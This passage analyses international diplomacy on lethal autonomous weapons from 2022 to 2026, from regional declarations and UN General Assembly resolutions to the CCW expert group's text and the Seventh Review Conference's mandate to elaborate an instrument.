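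The full communiqué appears in an annex to the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In its first part the delegates set out their reasons. New weapons raise new questions about the role of humans in war, human control is "paramount" for holding individuals and states accountable, and there is an urgent need for new prohibitions and regulations. In the second part they acknowledged the need for four further actions:

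1. to work together for "the urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument", with both prohibitions and regulations;
2. to take an active part in developing common positions that would advance such negotiations;
3. to continue cooperating with international organisations, civil society and academics;
4. to continue regional discussions on recommendations for the convention "and other multilateral forums".

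The first action went considerably further than the October statement because it specified the legal form. It was also stronger than two texts that other governments had presented a week earlier, on 16 February, neither of which involved new law. The United States had proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the Netherlands had issued a "call to action" after a conference in The Hague that it co-hosted with South Korea. Docherty and Mary Wareham, also of Human Rights Watch, compared the three in Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* and warned that the Dutch and American initiatives could encourage more investment in autonomous weapons.

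The fourth action was weaker. The delegates named the convention alongside other forums and did not choose between them, although Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) welcomed a decision "to work in alternative forums". They also set no date or host for negotiations. The communiqué contains no ban on weapons that target people, one of the campaign's main demands. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023) noted that the communiqué set a clear common goal without a roadmap. Article 36 considered it an important gain that the conference included Caribbean states that do not belong to the convention.

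Heads of state and government repeated the Belén communiqué's main commitments at the Ibero-American Summit in Santo Domingo on 25 March 2023, adding Andorra, Portugal and Spain to its supporters. Costa Rica then told the General Assembly that, in line with the communiqué, it would present a resolution on autonomous weapons with Austria and Mexico.

### From Luxembourg to Freetown

Luxembourg's defence ministry hosted the next conference, on 25 and 26 April 2023. The stated aim was to raise public awareness and give all sides a platform (Luxembourg government, *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference*, 2023). The Luxembourg government (2023) later reported about 200 people on site each day, 26 experts on five panels and a consultation with ten non-governmental organisations. Neither the government nor Article 36 mentions a joint text. Most participants wanted agreement soon on some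 kind of framework, but Article 36 judged the meeting "less ambitious" than the one in Belén (*Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023*). The conference also served a domestic purpose, since officials were then working out Luxembourg's own position.

In September 2023, the Caribbean Community's (CARICOM) agency for crime and security hosted a conference in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago. The country's attorney general supported the event, and the campaign was an official partner. Government representatives, the ICRC, UN agencies and academics took part. On 6 September the Caribbean governments adopted a declaration that supported a binding instrument and, unlike the Belén Communiqué, called for a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons".

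They also raised problems that had received less attention in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* lists among these the diversion of autonomous weapons to criminals and terrorist groups, and the use of such weapons in policing and at borders. The declaration encouraged work in the General Assembly "and other inclusive multilateral forums". It was therefore closer to the campaign's position than the Belén text was, both on what a treaty should contain and on where to discuss it.

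In December 2023 the Philippines hosted a meeting in Manila on perspectives from the Indo-Pacific. Participants exchanged views but did not issue a regional call for a treaty. Agreement on such a call would have been harder than in the Caribbean, because the region includes China, India, Japan and South Korea, which disagree widely about new law. In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted members of the Economic Community of West African States in Freetown, where they adopted a communiqué in favour of negotiating a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots (2024) praised both host governments for their leadership.

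Stop Killer Robots' *Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) concluded that the meetings had been essential for building momentum and for "expanding participation beyond the traditional arms control fora". The second claim is easier to verify, because Caribbean states outside the convention took part. As for momentum, campaigners counted 86 states as treaty supporters in early 2023 and more than 120 in October 2024. Regional declarations probably account for part of the increase, since each one can add several governments at once.

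### The Vienna conference

Austria hosted representatives of more than 140 countries in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024 for a conference titled "Humanity at the crossroads: autonomous weapons systems and the challenge of regulation". The conference produced a chair's summary, which did not bind the governments present.

In its reply to the UN Secretary-General, Austria described the summary as covering the nature of human control, accountability, compliance with humanitarian and human rights law, and ethical concerns about human dignity. It also called the situation a possible "Oppenheimer moment", after the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb. Austria wanted a treaty with prohibitions and regulations by 2026, the target that the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had set in a joint appeal in October 2023. It did not invite governments to a negotiating conference.

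### Resolution 78/241

The resolution that Costa Rica had announced became the General Assembly's first on autonomous weapons. The Assembly adopted it on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against, and China, Israel and Turkey were among those that abstained. The United States voted in favour.

The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the challenges that autonomous weapons raise and on the role of humans in the use of force. It also asked him to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and to report back the following year. The resolution did not commit governments to negotiate.

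India and Russia objected mainly to holding separate talks alongside the expert group. China, which abstained, raised a similar concern in its reply to the Secretary-General, arguing that the convention's discussions were making progress and that a "hasty attempt to start over" elsewhere could widen the differences between countries and undo what they had already agreed. This objection has some merit, because the states with the most advanced weapons take part in the expert group. But China also wanted to preserve the consensus rule, which had held up those discussions.

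The Secretary-General, António Guterres, published his report in July 2024. Forty-three states had replied individually, and others had made joint submissions. The report does not count the states that took each position, but describes them as "many" or "several". "Many" supported the two-tier approach, and "many" considered the expert group the appropriate forum. "Several" called for negotiations on a binding instrument, while "several" thought existing humanitarian law sufficient. States also disagreed on whether work elsewhere would help the expert group or fragment the discussion.

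In his own conclusions, Guterres called machines with the power to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant" and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026. He was more cautious about the forum, asking the convention's members to fulfil the expert group's mandate as soon as possible while encouraging the General Assembly to continue considering the issue, and suggesting it hold informal consultations.

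### Why negotiations did not begin

From 2022 to 2024, no government invited others to treaty talks, and the General Assembly did not adopt a negotiating mandate. In May 2024 the campaign recommended that the Assembly adopt one "as soon as possible", which would have required a much stronger resolution than 78/241.

A resolution to start negotiations might have passed. The campaign's count of more than 120 supporters was close to the 123 votes in favour of starting the nuclear ban negotiations. But such a resolution would probably have lost the support of the United States and some European governments, which had made the backing for the votes and statements of 2022 and 2023 so broad. Austria and its partners had repeatedly chosen wording that these governments could support. The follow-up resolution of December 2024 again provided for consultations rather than negotiations.

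Treaty supporters also disagreed about the forum. In November 2023 Costa Rica described a protocol to the convention as one way to reach a binding instrument. It was speaking for the convention's members among the 36 states behind the Belén and Ibero-American texts. Argentina, a sponsor of the draft protocol, told the Secretary-General that the convention was the appropriate forum, although discussions elsewhere could be useful. The campaign's count therefore included governments that wanted a treaty but had not agreed to negotiate it outside the convention. The expert group's new mandate gave them a reason to wait until 2026.

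The four governments that the campaign had praised in December 2021 acted very differently from one another. Austria did by far the most, leading the joint statement, co-sponsoring the resolution and hosting the Vienna conference. New Zealand supported this work but did not lead it. It signed the joint statement, attended the Belén conference as an observer and welcomed the resolution.

In July 2022, Norway and Germany, whose new governments had promised action, joined the Netherlands and four other states in asking the expert group's chair to describe the convention as the only place for the discussion. The United States did not support the proposal. Article 36 complained in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* (2022) that the proposal took up half a day of the meeting and that Norwegian and German diplomats were "thwarting their own political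 mandates". But both countries later signed the joint statement, and Germany also sent observers to Belén and welcomed the resolution.

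## Back to Geneva, 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly adopted its second resolution on autonomous weapons, 79/62, on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution called for informal consultations, which took place in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. All UN members could attend, including the more than sixty that do not belong to the convention and have no say in its decisions.

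In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch briefed the delegates as chair of the expert group and welcomed the interest of those new to the process. The consultations let their countries be heard, but there was no text to negotiate.

In November 2025 the First Committee, where the Assembly deals with disarmament, approved the next, more specific resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. In it, governments asked the convention's members to finish the expert group's work "with a view to future negotiation". The Assembly had previously asked for views, a report and consultations. Now it was using its large majorities to press the convention towards a treaty, without opening talks of its own.

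Naming negotiation as the goal may have lost the resolution some support. The United States, which had voted for the first resolution in 2023, voted against this one, as did Russia. The wording was not necessarily the reason for the US vote, since a new administration had taken office in January 2025. Russia had long objected to holding talks in two places, but this resolution sent the work back to the forum Russia preferred, so its vote suggests that it also objected to the goal.

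On 29 October 2026, less than three weeks before the Seventh Review Conference, the First Committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour. Support in the Assembly had been high since 2023, so the total is weak evidence that more governments had come to want a treaty.

### A text to negotiate from

The expert group had meanwhile produced a common draft, which treaty supporters had lacked in 2021. From 2024, in den Bosch revised this "rolling text" as delegations commented on it. It set out elements that an instrument could contain, as the group's 2023 mandate required.

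In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), by the campaign's monitoring project Automated Decision Research, quotes the countries as "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", so they were not asking to leave the convention. They repeated their view in a working paper for the members' annual meeting that November (United Nations, 2025) and credited the ICRC and non-governmental organisations with improving the text.

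Reaching Critical Will reported that members set the dates of the review conference at the annual meeting but did not yet have a president for it. The Eastern European states had given up their right to nominate one, and the right passed to the Non-Aligned Movement. Reaching Critical Will was not surprised that few delegations wanted the job, since some states had used procedural arguments to prevent substantive debate at earlier meetings. Julien Thöni, a Swiss ambassador, eventually became president.

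### The campaign's advice

After the 2025 vote, Stop Killer Robots urged governments to use the review conference to commit to immediate negotiations "with all those who are willing to do so". It still doubted that the convention's members could reach consensus on bold action, but in August 2026 it made the convention its first choice.

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) advised governments to support a mandate to negotiate a protocol on autonomous weapons at the conference. The campaign wanted a time limit and thought one year was enough. In December 2021 it had said an external process seemed to be the only way to make substantive progress, and in 2022 it had called the convention a failed forum. Now it said the exact procedure or forum was "less important than starting the process itself".

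The campaign made this change more for tactical reasons than out of new faith in consensus. The convention now had a draft that dozens of governments were willing to negotiate from, and nobody had offered to host talks elsewhere. The campaign also told governments that if some refused to take part, "those that still value international law" should go ahead without them.

Its fallback was Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of members, now 65 of the 128, call a negotiating conference open to every state, including non-members.

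On paper, there were enough votes to start negotiations. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. But a government that would welcome negotiations by consensus might hesitate to force them on Russia and the United States. The route could get negotiations started without Russia's agreement, but delegations would expect such a conference to adopt a protocol by consensus, so Russia could still attend and block the result unless the conference chose another voting procedure.

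In a joint appeal to governments in August, published by the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president also described the Geneva review conference as "the clearest path available" towards a decision to negotiate.

### The text of 4 September 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, at the end of a session that ran into the early hours of the next day. It had taken 30 days of formal meetings over three years. A week later in den Bosch presented the result to the committee preparing the conference. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he listed these elements:

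- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems, intended to remain useful as the technology changes;
- confirmation that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law that applies in armed conflict, and an explanation of how people exercise it;
- measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand its use and expected effects;
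- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The group had failed to agree on conclusions of this kind in 2021. Russia, the United States and the treaty's supporters had now all accepted a text that describes the weapons and follows the two-tier approach in outline. The report binds no government, so World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* was too generous in calling it the "first global accord" on autonomous weapons. The group recommended that the conference endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and decide by consensus how the group's work should continue.

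Consensus came at a price. Human Rights Watch reported that certain states, including Russia and the United States, had insisted on weakening provisions with wide support. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought many changes at the last minute. The final version differs from the earlier draft in four main ways:

- **Design and development:** The references to both are gone. This makes it harder to argue that governments must build human control into a weapon from the start, although the measures on a weapon's life cycle partly fill the gap.
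- **Scope:** The text covers only international humanitarian law, where the draft had covered all international law. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so the text offers little on policing and border control, which had worried Caribbean governments.
- **Ethics:** The reference to ethical considerations is gone, and with it any opening for the campaign's objection to reducing people to data.
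- **Technical qualities:** The words "predictability", "reliability", "explainability" and "traceability" are gone. They describe whether a commander can foresee what a weapon will do and whether an investigator can later establish why it did it. The requirement that people can understand a weapon's effects keeps part of this in more general terms.

The text also lacks a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which campaigners called a major omission. This omission predated the final week. The campaign had already written in August that governments had not addressed such weapons in the group, and it wanted them to do so during the negotiations. Human Rights Watch still considered the weakened text a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

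Governments drew different conclusions from the report. Austria told the preparatory committee that another discussion mandate would not resolve the issues the group had left open, and that the elements should be the basis for negotiating a protocol. Britain wanted a next step that could win broad support and preserve the new consensus. China supported developing rules within the convention, under a mandate acceptable to everyone.

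Russia welcomed the report but wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. It saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, since humanitarian law already applies and it thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It agreed that complying with humanitarian law requires human control, but thought each state should decide how to exercise that control. Leaving this decision to each state is hard to reconcile with a treaty, which would set a common minimum.

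### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with another Russian objection over observers. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported that the dispute disrupted the first day. Russia had made similar objections at the annual meetings of 2023 and 2024, but this time the delay took up part of the only week members had to agree on a mandate.

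Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed before the meeting that members launch negotiations on a binding protocol, one of several competing proposals. All of them except Panama had signed the 2021 statement against the misuse of consensus. Belgium and Ireland had not been on Human Rights Watch's list of treaty supporters at that time, so the treaty's supporters had gained two previously uncommitted European governments.

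Peru, whose ambassador chaired the committee responsible for the subject, submitted its own proposal, as did the United States. Britain, France and Germany submitted one jointly. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, much as it had in 2021. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. It also cited its 2024 working paper, where it had said that the expert group must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests.

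The conference was due to end on Friday 20 November but went on until after four o'clock on Saturday morning. Thöni explained in The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", and delegations settled on "elaborate".

Press reports disagree about who was mainly responsible. Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*, blamed Russia for the failure to open formal negotiations. A Swiss report reproduced by Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, singled out the United States among the opponents. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) listed Russia, the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules, but said Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome. There was again no vote to settle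 the matter. Russia's obstruction was the most visible, but the United States did not want a treaty mandate either, and under the consensus rule its objection alone would have been enough to block one.

### The count of 98 states

Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published a new figure under the headline *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist described the same count more loosely, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument. A government that is open to a treaty may accept one if others insist but never ask for one itself, so the headline probably overstates how many governments were actively seeking a treaty.

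The count of 98 is also lower than the 130 supporters the campaign had counted in August, but support had not necessarily fallen. The August total covered the whole world and must have included countries outside the convention, which has only 128 members. It also recorded positions accumulated over time, while the 98 came from one conference. The 76 states that Human Rights Watch reported in September had met a narrower test, readiness to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's work.

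News reports that "around 100" or "nearly 100" countries favour binding rules match the campaign's number, though they may have relied on it. If all 98 countries were members of the convention, they made up about three-quarters of its membership. Even the stricter figure of 70 members is a majority. In 2021, the campaign could not show a majority without relying on statements by whole blocs.

### What the new mandate requires

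Thöni said the members had agreed "to launch the elaboration of an international instrument" on these weapons. The expert group is to write it in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The table compares this mandate with the previous two, whose wording is in United Nations (2022) and United Nations (2025).

| | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
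| Task | Consider proposals and elaborate "possible measures" | Formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" | Elaborate an international instrument |
| Legal form | Open | Open, "without prejudging its nature" | Open until the drafting ends |
| Time allowed | No deadline; ten days of meetings in 2022 | Preferably by the end of 2025, with a report to the 2026 conference | Two years, 2027 and 2028 |

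The verb that replaced "negotiate" had already appeared in the 2021 mandate, but with a different object. The group could satisfy the 2021 mandate by discussing possible measures, whereas the new one requires it to produce a document. The United States, which had objected even to the word "instrument" in December 2021, accepted it five years later, with the instrument's legal form left open.

A mandate to "elaborate" a text can lead to a treaty, as it did after the General Assembly told a committee in 2019 to elaborate a convention on cybercrime. But governments had named the legal form of that text in advance. In the autonomous weapons talks, Russia and the United States can take part in drafting for two years and still refuse to make the result binding.

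Thöni told the news agency AFP that the work should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which are lawful but open to regulation. This is the two-tier approach, which may lead to few new prohibitions. If the group bans only weapons that humanitarian law already forbids, an autonomous weapon that attacks soldiers accurately could remain legal, although the campaign wants to ban it too.

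### Reactions

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Switzerland presided over the conference, so the ministry had an interest in presenting it as a success, but it also pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that one could see the glass as half empty. Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, when he leaves office (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)).

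The ICRC (2026) regretted that members had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and repeated its call for binding rules. A diplomat who took part told reporters that the military powers had raised many obstacles to a protocol, but that a protocol was still possible and the mandate was short.

Stop Killer Robots was harsher, calling the result a "watered-down mandate" without a clear path to a binding instrument. It also criticised the delay in prohibiting weapons that target people. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that armed forces were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch also found the outcome disappointing because the technology was "racing ahead".

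The campaign's argument about time is stronger than it was in 2021. Even if the group finishes on schedule and recommends a protocol, members must still adopt it and enough states must accept it before it enters into force. Meanwhile, governments will keep buying and using autonomous weapons, and those that come to depend on them will have more to lose from a ban.

Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, said that states had agreed "it is sufficient to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". This understates the group's mandate, which is to draft an instrument, but the mandate guarantees only discussion if the group cannot agree. The institute called on governments to take the negotiations to another forum.
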